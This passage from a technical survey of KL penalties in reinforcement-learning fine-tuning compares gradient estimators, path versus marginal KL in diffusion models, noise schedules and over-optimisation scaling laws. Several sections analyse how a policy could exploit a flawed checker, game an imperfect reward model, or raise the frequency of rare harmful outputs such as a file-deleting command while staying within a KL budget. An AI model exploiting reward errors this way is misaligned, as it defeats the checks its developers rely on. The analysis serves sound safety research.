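| GRPO | Frozen | Local (K3 in the loss) | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving average | Moving average | Local (K3 in the loss) | 34.8% |

Zhang and Ba take the low score of WARP, an alignment method built around averaging the weights of trained policies, as confirmation that the penalty should be local. The comparison with ordinary GRPO changes the reference as well as the penalty. GRPO with a moving reference is a closer match but still a different training method. WARP also barely improved on the untrained model, so its settings may have suited the task badly. The appendix on the two penalties derives their gradients but reports no run that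 switches only between them.

Their other results show how much the direction of the KL could matter. In the top-k experiments described earlier, which all used local penalties and a moving reference, forward KL scored 5.9 points higher than the unbiased reverse KL, though at half the learning rate. That gap is larger than the 3.6 points GRPO gained from the moving reference. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that the reverse KL set-ups did better.

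Response length could also explain part of the disagreement, because the noise from the later-token term grows with the number of tokens that follow. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum then has a standard deviation of 3.2 over 1,000 tokens and 10 over 10,000. With β = 0.05, the penalty on the first token has a standard deviation of 0.16 in the shorter response and 0.5 in the longer one. A pass/fail reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with 10,000 tokens the penalty would be at least as noisy as the reward. With β = 0.001, the penalty's standard deviation would be only 0.01. Shah and colleagues used large coefficients but short responses in their main tests, so those tests don't show how the exact gradient performs on very long chains of reasoning.

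### Tests with the same KL direction

Tang and Munos come closest to changing only the treatment of later tokens. They used on-policy distillation to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model (the policy) to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one (the reference) on answers to MATH problems. There was no reward, so the only aim was to lower the sequence-level KL, and the two models started far apart.

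Putting K3 in the loss did little to lower the sequence-level KL. The correct local gradient of the reverse KL did lower it, and the whole-response gradient lowered it faster. Reducing noise with a leave-one-out baseline sped this up further, as did dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens. The local and whole-response gradients used the same KL direction and the same reference, so those can't explain the difference between them.

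But the test measures the quantity that the whole-response gradient is designed to minimise. Zhang and Ba could accept the result and still prefer the local penalty, because they do not think the lowest sequence-level KL produces the best reasoning model.

In a second test, which included a reward, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH and compared the training reward that each method reached at a given KL. K1 in the loss was the least efficient regardless of the coefficient. K3 in the loss and the correct estimate gave similar results at β = 0.001. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed too close to the reference for the direction of the KL to matter, and that longer training might reveal a difference between the two methods.

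Tang and Munos got different results from Shah and colleagues, although both groups trained similar models on the same problems. Their coefficients were very different (0.001 against 0.05 and above), and one group measured training reward at a given KL while the other measured final scores at a given β. Matching runs by KL removes some of the difference in how strongly the penalties pull on the model.

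### Who writes the prefixes

The later-token term exists only because the policy generates its own prefixes. If the reference generated them, changing the policy would not change which prefixes appear, so the local gradient of the forward KL would be the exact gradient of the sequence-level forward KL. But training would then compare the models on text the reference tends to generate, which may differ greatly from what the policy generates after many updates.

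*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) separates the choice of which model generates the prefixes from the choice of KL direction. With a sequence-level KL, the direction determines which model must generate the prefixes. Reverse KL requires the model being trained, and forward KL requires the model it imitates. A token-level loss allows all four combinations of model and direction.

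Researchers trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to imitate three larger ones on maths problems, and measured the entropy of its next-token distributions. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, wherever the prefixes came from. Letting the smaller model write its own prefixes raised entropy somewhat, but the KL direction had two to three times as large an effect. Each result comes from a single run.

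This suggests that the direction of the KL alone could have caused the lower entropy that Shah and colleagues found with K1 in the reward, since that set-up uses reverse KL. Counting the effect on later tokens may have contributed nothing. The comparison is indirect, because the distillation runs had no reward and measured entropy, not the quality of answers.

All of these distillation runs used local gradients. Zucchet and Linderman note that distillation methods rarely include the later-token term because dropping it considerably reduces noise, although it biases the gradient. They also show that forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient when the two models are close, which fits the similar results at β = 0.001. That result concerns the direction of the KL and is no reason to expect the later-token term to disappear when the models are close. In the A/B example, however small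 the later divergence is, the whole-response penalty moves B below 0.5, while the local penalty keeps it at 0.5.

### An experiment to separate the factors

A direct test would train the same model four times, each time with a different penalty. The penalties would differ only in KL direction and in whether they count a choice's effect on later tokens. In every run, the policy would generate the prefixes.

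| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Own token only | Half the squared log-ratio of each token, in the loss | K3 in the loss |
| Own and later tokens | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss, with the forward KL of the later tokens subtracted from the reward |

Shah and colleagues compared K1 in the reward with K3 in the loss, which differ both in the direction of the KL and in whether they count later tokens. Testing the local reverse KL penalty as well would be enough to split their gain into two parts. Comparing it with K1 in the reward would measure the effect of counting later tokens, and comparing it with K3 in the loss would measure the effect of direction. Testing the fourth penalty in the table would show whether later tokens matter equally under forward KL. This requires estimating the forward KL at each later position, which the top-k estimator can do.

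Running all four penalties with a frozen reference and again with a moving one would test whether Zhang and Ba's advice depends on their choice of reference. Each penalty would need its own range of coefficients, because the same β gives a different strength in each. Comparing accuracy at equal total KL, as well as at each penalty's best β, would keep a difference in strength from being mistaken for a difference in method.

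The runs should also cover response limits from about 1,000 tokens to well over 10,000. If the local penalty helps because it leaves out noise and doesn't discourage long, unusual solutions, its advantage should grow with the limit. Using a checker with a known flaw would test whether a local penalty also makes it easier for the policy to settle on an opening that leads to a response that exploits the flaw.

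## Whether changes to intermediate steps should count

A penalty summed over denoising steps also counts changes that leave the finished images the same, so its size depends partly on how the sampler produces those images.

### What the path KL adds

The chain rule also works backwards. Draw the finished image $x_0$ first, then the noisy images $x_{1:T}$ that led to it, and the path KL splits in two:

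$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x_0)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is never negative, so the marginal KL is never larger than the path KL. This is the data-processing inequality, which also gives DPOK's bound. The two KLs are equal when, for any given finished image, both models have the same distribution over the paths that lead to it. The KL over texts is related to the KL over token strings in the same way.

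In a simple one-step generator, each "picture" is a single number $x_0$. The starting noise $x_1$ is standard normal, and $x_0$ given $x_1$ is normal with mean $0.8x_1$ and variance 0.36. The variance of $x_0$ is therefore $0.64+0.36=1$, so the finished pictures are also standard normal. Changing the mean to $-0.8x_1$ leaves their distribution the same, so the marginal KL is zero. But the two means differ by $1.6x_1$, so the per-step KL is $2.56x_1^2/0.72$, which averages 3.56 nats. With β = 0.1, the path penalty subtracts an average of 0.36 from the reward for a change that doesn't affect the distribution of pictures.

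If the mean is $ax_1$ and the variance is $1-a^2$, the flip adds $2a^2/(1-a^2)$ nats of KL divergence. This equals 98.5 nats at $a=0.99$ and grows without limit as the step becomes deterministic. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, derive the same dependence for a standard diffusion sampler.

These extra nats don't necessarily distort the result of training, because flipping the sign doesn't increase the reward. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimal policy under a path penalty keeps the pretrained model's "bridges", the distributions of paths that lead to a given final output, so its path KL equals its marginal KL. The proof assumes that fine-tuning can also change the distribution of the starting noise.

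### The bias from fixed starting noise

Most training leaves the starting noise alone. The optimal policy can then only redistribute probability among the images that each starting point $x_T$ can reach:

$$\pi^{*}(x_T,x_0)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_T,x_0)\,\frac{e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}{Z(x_T)},\qquad Z(x_T)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_T\big].$$

Starting points that tend to produce good images have a large $Z(x_T)$, and dividing by it removes their advantage. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) call this the initial value function bias in *Adjoint Matching*. If no noise is added after the start, each starting point leads to one image, so fine-tuning under this penalty has no effect, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Language models do not have this problem because their responses do not start from random noise.

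In the one-number generator, suppose the reward equals $x_0$ and β = 1. The formula for the optimal policy gives finished pictures with a mean of 1. With fixed starting noise, the best policy adds 0.36 to the mean of the step, so the finished pictures have a mean of 0.36. A penalty on the finished pictures alone would give the same result with a coefficient of $1/0.36=2.78$.

| Weight $a$ on the starting noise | Cost of flipping the sign | Mean with fixed starting noise | Equivalent coefficient on the marginal KL |
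|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 nats | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.56 nats | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 98.5 nats | 0.02 | 50 |

So a path penalty with β = 1 can be as strict as a marginal penalty with β = 50, depending on how much of the starting noise survives. This conversion between the two values of β is specific to this reward. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) studies the related problem of steering a model towards high rewards without retraining it. With a quadratic reward, Dandapanthula and Boffi find that when the sampler retains information about its starting noise, the mean moves too little and the variance is too large. No change in β would correct both errors.

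### Removing the bias

One remedy is to train the starting noise too. Its best distribution is the original one multiplied by $Z(x_T)$, which cancels the division by that factor. In the example, the mean of the starting noise moves to 0.8, so the mean after the step is $0.8\times0.8+0.36=1$, as it should be. The starting noise accounts for 0.32 nats of KL and the step for 0.18, and their sum of 0.5 nats equals the marginal KL.

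Uehara and colleagues' method, ELEGANT, first learns to predict $Z$ from the starting noise, then trains a second diffusion process to generate better starting noise, and finally fine-tunes the main model. They compared it with PPO plus a KL penalty on two tasks, designing fluorescent proteins and designing DNA sequences that bind to a human protein. They measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one generated sequence into another.

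| Task | Method | Reward | Path KL (nats) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | Pretrained model | 0.90 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Protein | PPO with KL penalty | 0.96 | 95 | 2.0 |
| Protein | ELEGANT | 0.98 | 32 | 2.2 |
| DNA | Pretrained model | 0.45 | 0 | 5.3 |
| DNA | PPO with KL penalty | 0.98 | 110 | 2.2 |
| DNA | ELEGANT | 0.98 | 82 | 2.5 |

For DNA, the true binding strength of every sequence is known. In a separate comparison at a higher coefficient, ELEGANT reached 0.88 on true binding strength, PPO reached 0.84, and ELEGANT without the penalty or the trained noise reached 0.76. ELEGANT also uses the reward model's gradient, which PPO does not, so the gains over PPO may have little to do with the starting noise.

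*Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) makes this approach rigorous and extends it to divergences other than KL. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) trains only the starting noise and keeps the generator fixed. Among all noise distributions that produce the desired images, it finds the one with the smallest KL from the original noise. That distribution makes a starting point more or less likely only according to the image that point produces, so its KL equals the marginal KL of the images.

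Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that learning the starting noise requires an extra model. They instead add so much noise early in sampling that the finished image is independent of the starting point. $Z(x_T)$ is then the same for every starting point, and the bias disappears. For a flow model whose time runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), this "memoryless" schedule is

$$\sigma(t)=\sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}},$$

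which is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. They prove that it is the only schedule in their family that allows a developer to fine-tune with noise, generate images with any other noise level, including none, and still obtain the tilted distribution. In a one-dimensional test, fine-tuning with constant noise gave a visibly biased distribution, while the memoryless schedule gave the right one.

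Flow-GRPO uses less noise than the memoryless schedule. Its σ halfway through denoising is 0.7, against 1.41. By Wu and colleagues' formula for its sampler, a first step from $t=1$ to $t=0.9$ keeps 0.655 times the starting noise and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. The finished image therefore still depends on the starting noise, and Flow-GRPO's β is probably stricter than the same β would be if applied to finished images.

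Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) accept the bias. In *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, they fine-tune with no noise after the start because the memoryless schedule's very large early noise slows training. They acknowledge that the result is not exactly the tilted distribution, but doubt that developers need it to be. On two image generators, their method raised the scores from several reward models and kept the images diverse. Without noise after the start, any change to the velocity would make the path KL infinite, so they penalise the size of the change instead, either squared or raised to a higher power. Their coefficient therefore does not set a penalty per nat of KL.

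### How the noise schedule sets the price

Even without the starting-noise bias, the path KL depends on how much noise the sampler adds during training. Wu and colleagues calculate this dependence exactly for one family of samplers. At time $t$, the velocity prediction $v$ gives an estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0=x_t-tv$, and of the noise in it, $\hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)v$. The sampler combines the two into the image at the next time, $s$:

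$$x_s=(1-s)\,\hat x_0+k\,\hat\epsilon+f\,\xi,\qquad k^2+f^2=s^2.$$

Here $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise, $k$ sets how much of the predicted noise the sampler keeps, and $f$ sets how much fresh noise it adds. Changing the prediction by $\Delta v$ moves the mean of $x_s$ by $-\big[t(1-s)-(1-t)k\big]\Delta v$. Dividing this shift by the standard deviation $f$ gives the sensitivity $G$, and the Gaussian formula then gives the KL:

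$$G=\frac{t(1-s)-(1-t)k}{f},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{G^2}{2}\,\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2.$$

As $f$ approaches zero, $G$ grows without limit, as it did in the sign-flip example. Adding as much fresh noise as possible does not always minimise $G$, because keeping some predicted noise also reduces the shift in the mean. The minimum is at $k=s^2(1-t)/\big(t(1-s)\big)$, where

$$G^2=\frac{(t-s)(t+s-2ts)}{s^2}.$$

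For a given endpoint $s$, this minimum rises with the length of the step.

The next table applies the formulas to Wu and colleagues' video schedule. It compares their noise split with that of Flow-CPS, an earlier method that keeps the same proportion of predicted noise at every step. A setting φ between 0 and 1 controls this proportion, and a higher φ means more fresh noise.

| Step | KL per unit of $\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2$, best split | Flow-CPS, φ = 0.7 | Flow-CPS, φ = 0.3 |
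|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.938 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.0108 |
| 0.938 to 0.833 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 | 0.0421 |
| 0.833 to 0.625 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.300 |

Even with the best split, the same change $\Delta v$ in the network's prediction produces 50 times as much KL at the third step as at the first. At the third step, moving from the best split to φ = 0.3 multiplies the KL by 2.7. These differences in KL don't affect the images that users receive, because those images come from a sampler without added noise. In that sampler, the step changes by $-(t-s)\Delta v$ whatever split the training used.

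The weights that Wu and colleagues put on the reward and KL terms, described earlier, make the penalty for a given change in velocity the same at every step and for every noise split. The reweighted penalty therefore no longer depends on the training noise, but it is also no longer proportional to the path KL.

Other methods deliberately penalize KL more heavily at some steps than at others. Han and colleagues allow a separate coefficient at every step. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of the reward at early steps, which have less influence on the final image, but leaves the weight of the KL unchanged. With 50 steps and a discount of 0.9 per step, a nat of KL at the first step would be penalized 175 times as heavily, relative to the reward, as a nat at the last.

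### Results of Geo-FSRL

Wu and colleagues tested their full method, Geo-FSRL, on an image generator and a video generator that each use four steps. HPSv3 is a reward model for human preference, and VideoAlign-MQ is a reward model for motion quality.

| Training | Images, HPSv3 | Video, HPSv3 | Video, VideoAlign-MQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.17 | 4.13 | 0.25 |
| Flow-GRPO | 13.62 | 7.29 | 1.05 |
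| Flow-CPS | 13.90 | 8.15 | 1.26 |
| Geo-FSRL | 14.05 | 9.24 | 2.07 |

Five people also compared 20 pairs of images without knowing which method had made them. Geo-FSRL received 58% of the overall preference votes against Flow-CPS, a small lead in a small sample.

The image ablation gives little support to the noise split by itself. When Wu and colleagues removed the weights on the reward term but kept those on the KL term, Geo-FSRL scored 13.61 and Flow-CPS 13.69. With both sets of weights, the scores were 14.05 and 13.90. Geo-FSRL made most of its gain over the original model (12.17) without the reward weights, but scored higher than Flow-CPS only with them. Each score comes from a single run.

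The larger lead on video also calls for caution, because Wu and colleagues ran Flow-CPS there at φ = 0.3, a value they chose because it is far from their optimum. At φ = 0.7, its $G$ would have been within about 1% of the minimum at two of the three steps. All the automatic scores were training rewards, so they measure how well each method optimised, not how far the images drifted from the original model's. No run removed the weights on the KL term, so the experiments don't test whether a penalty should depend on the training noise.

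### Penalising the finished images

The argument for a marginal penalty is that people care about the final images, not the steps that produced them. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that diversity and resemblance to the pretrained model are both properties of the output distribution, while the usual penalty acts on the sampling dynamics. A marginal penalty would also give β the same meaning for any number of steps and any noise schedule.

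Defenders of the path penalty can reply that it is computable and that the intermediate images affect how well the network performs, even if they don't matter to the user. The network learned to denoise the noisy images produced in pretraining. If fine-tuning leads it to very different ones, it may denoise them poorly. Keeping the original paths also helps when developers train with one sampler and release the model with another, since both samplers rely on the same relation between noisy and clean images.

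A method can treat the whole image as one action for the reward without doing so for the penalty. Passaro and colleagues describe a family of methods that treat the reward this way, approximating the image's log-probability with an evidence lower bound. The methods reportedly train up to about 50 times faster than those that follow each step, but they usually still penalise the squared change in velocity, which does not treat the image as one action.

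Anil and colleagues control the marginal KL without calculating it. They draw images from the reference, keep those with high rewards and train on them in the ordinary way. If they keep the better image of each pair, the distribution of kept images is the reference distribution multiplied by $2F$, where $F$ is the share of reference images with a lower reward. When no two rewards are equal, the marginal KL is $\log2-\tfrac12=0.19$ nats, whatever the noise schedule. Keeping the best of four gives 0.64 nats. The selection rule takes the place of β, though the trained model may not reproduce the distribution of kept images exactly.

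They also propose a compromise between path and marginal penalties. The method selects partly denoised images by the rewards of the finished ones and trains the model only up to that point, after which the reference model completes the image. The selection controls the KL at the intermediate point. This KL is an upper bound on the marginal KL because both models finish the image in the same way. Stopping earlier makes the distribution easier to learn but the reward harder to predict. In a test on molecules, the variance left in the reward was 0.134 at the start and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps remaining. On Stable Diffusion 2, the method improved a measure of how well images match their prompts by 8.81% over the original model.

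Passaro and colleagues apply a penalty to the finished images by giving each sample an extra reward. One version compares images directly and rewards an image for being close to the reference's images and far from the policy's other images. Another rewards an image for looking different from others made for the same prompt. The code computes these rewards from the current group of images and adds them to the advantages, so training doesn't require image probabilities.

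Adding a penalty on the output raised diversity by up to 29% and reduced drift from the pretrained model by up to 12%, at the same reward as a baseline with a tuned velocity penalty. In one test, the version that compares images directly reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with 9% more diversity and 7% more training time. The method also keeps the velocity penalty on the path, for stability and to limit drift, so the results support adding an output penalty but don't show that it can replace the velocity penalty. The new penalties don't measure KL, so their coefficients can't be converted into a penalty per nat.

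### Reasoning that changes while answers stay the same

A language model that reasons before it answers also has intermediate steps, and a user may read only the answer. Suppose the policy matches the reference except that it always opens its reasoning with a phrase the reference opens with 2% of the time, and the phrase doesn't affect the rest of the response. The KL over whole responses is then $\log50=3.9$ nats, while the KL over answers is zero.

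As with images, penalizing changes to the reasoning need not bias the optimum. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) shows in general that if the total reward depends only on the final state, the optimal policy's distribution over final states is the tilted distribution. Every response starts from its prompt, so the starting-noise problem does not arise. A penalty on the whole response therefore leads to the same distribution over answers as a penalty on the answer alone, provided that training reaches the optimum. Until then, the policy also incurs a penalty for rewording its reasoning.

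A penalty on the answer alone would be hard to compute, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. It also wouldn't limit how the reasoning changes, which matters to anyone who reads the reasoning.

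## Whether equal total KL means equal caution

Suppose two policies each have a total KL of 10 nats from the reference over 1,000-token responses. The first spreads the 10 nats evenly, at 0.01 nats per token. If the reference chose between "yes" and "no" with equal probability at some token, 0.01 nats would raise "yes" from 50% to about 57%. The second policy matches the reference at 999 tokens, but at the remaining position it always writes a token that the reference gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

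The totals are equal because KL measures how easily an observer could tell two models apart from their outputs. A single token reveals little about the first policy, but over a whole response it writes about 571 "yes" tokens where the reference writes 500, give or take 16. One token is enough to identify the second policy. KL does not measure how much either change matters. It would be the same whether the rare token was an unusual greeting or the start of a command that deletes a user's files.

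### How common a rare response can become

A total KL does limit how often a policy can do something that the reference rarely does. Say the reference produces some kind of response with probability $p$ and the policy produces it with probability $q$. Ignoring every other detail of the responses cannot increase the KL, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

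The table applies this to a response that the reference produces once in a million tries.

| Total KL (nats) | Highest possible frequency under the policy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

A developer who wants to guarantee a frequency below 1% would have to keep the total KL under about 0.08 nats. InstructGPT-style penalties allow far more.

KL is also an average over responses, so a policy can concentrate its deviation in some of them. The reference writes the exploit in the earlier example about twice in $10^{22}$ responses. With a KL of 10 nats, a policy can write it 21% of the time if it otherwise follows the reference.

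### Decisions that take a single token

Some tokens matter more than others because they determine what comes next. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide a reasoning model's response into attempts and decisions. An attempt is a passage of reasoning, often hundreds of tokens long, that ends in a candidate answer. A decision is the choice to stop or try again, which they treat as one token. When the code sums the penalty over tokens, an attempt of $L$ tokens contributes $L$ terms and a decision contributes one. They conclude that the penalty limits changes in how the model writes much more than changes in how it decides, while the reward acts on both equally.

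For example, suppose a policy differs from the reference by 0.01 nats at each token of a 300-token attempt, for a total of 3 nats. Suppose also that after a wrong answer the reference tries again 10% of the time and the policy 90% of the time, which adds 1.76 nats. With β = 0.05, the slight rewording reduces the reward by 0.15, while the large change in how often the model tries to correct its mistakes reduces it by only 0.09.

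This asymmetry could help a model learn to check its work. If one token determines whether a policy refuses a request or runs a command, it would also let the policy change that choice with only a small KL penalty.

The effective coefficient is the same at every token, so the argument does not show that a nat of KL is penalized less at a decision than elsewhere. A whole-response penalty can even have a stronger effect on the decision to retry, because that decision's gradient includes the KL of the next attempt. Zhao and colleagues' own equations contain this term. A local penalty, such as GRPO's, omits it.

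The worked example also overstates the effect. It follows one response in which the model gives a wrong answer, retries, gives the right answer and stops. The KL term pulls on the parameter for answering with a strength of 0.186, against 0.079 for the decision to retry and 0.002 for the decision to stop. The calculation multiplies each answer's log-ratio by eight because the answers are eight tokens long, but the log-ratio of a complete answer is already the sum over its tokens. Without the extra factor of eight, the three figures become 0.003, 0.021 and 0.002, and the KL term pulls most strongly on the decision to retry.

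In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. They trained one version by reinforcement learning and another by imitation of solutions that included corrections. Both did well on easy new problems. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the reinforcement learning version scored 90% and the imitation version 49%. With a nine-digit number, the scores were 34% and 0%. The researchers estimated that the reinforcement learning version still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers on hard problems, while the imitation version rejected almost none.

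These results support the claim that reinforcement learning teaches better decisions than imitation does, but they are not evidence about the KL penalty, because every reinforcement learning run used the same penalty. The training code also put K3 in the loss with β = 0.001, whereas the theory assumes KL is in the reward. To test the asymmetry, researchers would have to vary β and measure how far the decision tokens and the other tokens move.

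### Bounds for long responses

Two papers on training stability examine how errors grow with the length of a response. They bound the error in using training samples to predict how much an update will raise the expected reward. Both concern the distance between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the samples, not the distance from the reference model. The training and generating policies differ because a system may generate text with weights that are a few updates old, and because separate programs for generation and training round numbers differently.

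*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a classical bound that grows with the square of the response length $T$. At each position, the error is at most a constant times the product of two factors. The first is how much the choice of the next token can change, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the largest token-level KL at any prefix. The second is how much the distribution of prefixes has already shifted.

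The classical bound assumes that the second factor grows by a fixed amount per token, so it is proportional to $t\sqrt{\delta}$ at position $t$, and the sum of the products grows as $T^2$. Li and colleagues first apply the chain rule, which limits the KL between the prefix distributions to $t\delta$. The second factor is then proportional to $\sqrt{t\delta}$, and the sum grows as $T^{1.5}$. A third bound replaces $t\delta$ with the KL of the whole response, which does not depend on $t$, so the sum grows as $T$ for a given total KL.

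The table uses their example of 4,096 tokens, with a maximum token-level KL of 0.0001 nats and a total KL of 0.01 nats. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Growth with length | Bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $T^2$ | $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | 1,677 |
| $T^{1.5}$ | $\tfrac43T^{1.5}\delta$ | 35.0 |
| $T$ | $2T\sqrt{\delta\cdot\mathrm{KL}_{\text{total}}}$ | 8.2 |

The best bound falls to 4.1 if the differences are measured by total variation, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. An update would then need a predicted gain above 4.1 for the guarantee to apply, although the true gain cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues nevertheless call their guarantees non-vacuous. The largest token-level KL would have to be about 0.0000003 nats to bring the $T^{1.5}$ bound down to 0.1.

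All of these bounds depend on the largest token-level KL, and a small total KL does not limit it. Li and colleagues prove this with two models that agree everywhere except after one prefix, where their token-level KL is 1 nat. If that prefix occurs with probability $p$, the total KL is $p$ nats. As $p$ approaches zero, so does the total, but the largest token-level KL stays at 1 nat.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two bounds for the same kind of error. One grows as $T^2$ and depends on the largest total variation at any token. The other depends only on the expected sum of the total variations along a response. If the total variation is 0.005 at each of 4,096 positions, the first bound is 839 and the second is 82. If it is 0.005 at only 20 of those positions and zero elsewhere, the first bound is still 839 but the second falls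 to 0.4. A guarantee therefore doesn't always require the maximum, though a sum of 0.1 could come from one large shift or many small ones.

### What carries over to a reference penalty

The proof about the rare prefix applies to any two models, so a model with a small total KL from the reference can still deviate greatly from it after an unusual prompt or opening. The growth with $T$ does not apply to a reference penalty, because it describes errors in predicting an update's effect from another policy's samples, and a reference penalty involves no such prediction. The thresholds don't apply either, because a limit that suits one update would be far too tight for the total distance from the original model after thousands of updates.

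The experiments give a reason to look beyond averages in both settings. To stabilise training on maths problems, Li and colleagues discarded every response that broke a limit on token-level KL. A limit of 0.05 nats on the largest value worked, and so did a limit of 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 failed separately but succeeded together. As a side effect, the method discards longer responses more often, because they have more chances to break the limit on the largest value.

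Qi and colleagues traced a collapse in training to a very small share of updates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should have reached 100% accuracy. Training collapsed when updates were not limited. It became stable when they blocked only the updates that, after a bad response, would leave a token's probability at least 0.5 lower than when the model generated it. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, so they would have had little effect on an average over all tokens. Blocking only drops of 0.8 or more was not enough to stabilize training.

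Qi and colleagues also criticise PPO's clipping, which limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. Raising a token from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, so clipping blocks any further increase. Lowering one from 0.99 to 0.80 moves far more probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. KL ranks the two changes correctly: if all other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the first has a KL of 0.04 nats and the second 0.43. A KL penalty therefore avoids this problem, but only on average, because K1 is 4.6 whenever the policy samples the token raised to 0.01.

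Their results also support Lambert's argument that controlling distance from the original model is the wrong way to keep training stable. Training collapsed even when they limited distance from the generating policy, using probabilities that the training program recomputed from the same weights.

### KL as a measure of over-optimisation

Many researchers use total KL to measure how hard training has pushed a policy against an imperfect reward model. This practice owes much to Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 fitted curves to the gold reward as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

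$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses from the original model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The curve for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to results with $n$ up to 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and the fitted curve correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

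Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward, and also to over-optimise. The KL of best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which grows slowly with $n$. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting any reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

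In robot control, the KL can be large without a large change in behaviour. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept the average actions of a reference policy fixed and reduced only their randomness. As the variance approached zero, the KL and its gradients grew very large and training became unstable. As with the image samplers described earlier, the same small difference produces a larger KL when there is less noise. Similarly, when a language model is almost certain about a formatting token, choosing a harmless alternative may add more KL than changing the substance of an answer.

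*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same general pattern in methods that, like DPO, train directly on preferences. With GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length changed how much quality the models gained at each KL, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

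The KL at which over-optimisation begins also depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move $K$ nats, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

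where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond $K=\log(1+2pM)$, the data cannot support any further gain, and a policy that keeps moving risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Taking $p=1$ for simplicity, this limit is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only about 6 nats. A policy 10 nats from the reference would exceed the limit with 600 comparisons but not with 300,000.

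To test how the amount of data matters, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and trained much smaller reward models on $M$ of its comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ could reach grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both fitted much better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. These experiments selected or reweighted samples from the original model and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL, so a KL budget taken from these experiments would probably be too strict for it.

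### Bad behaviour close to the reference

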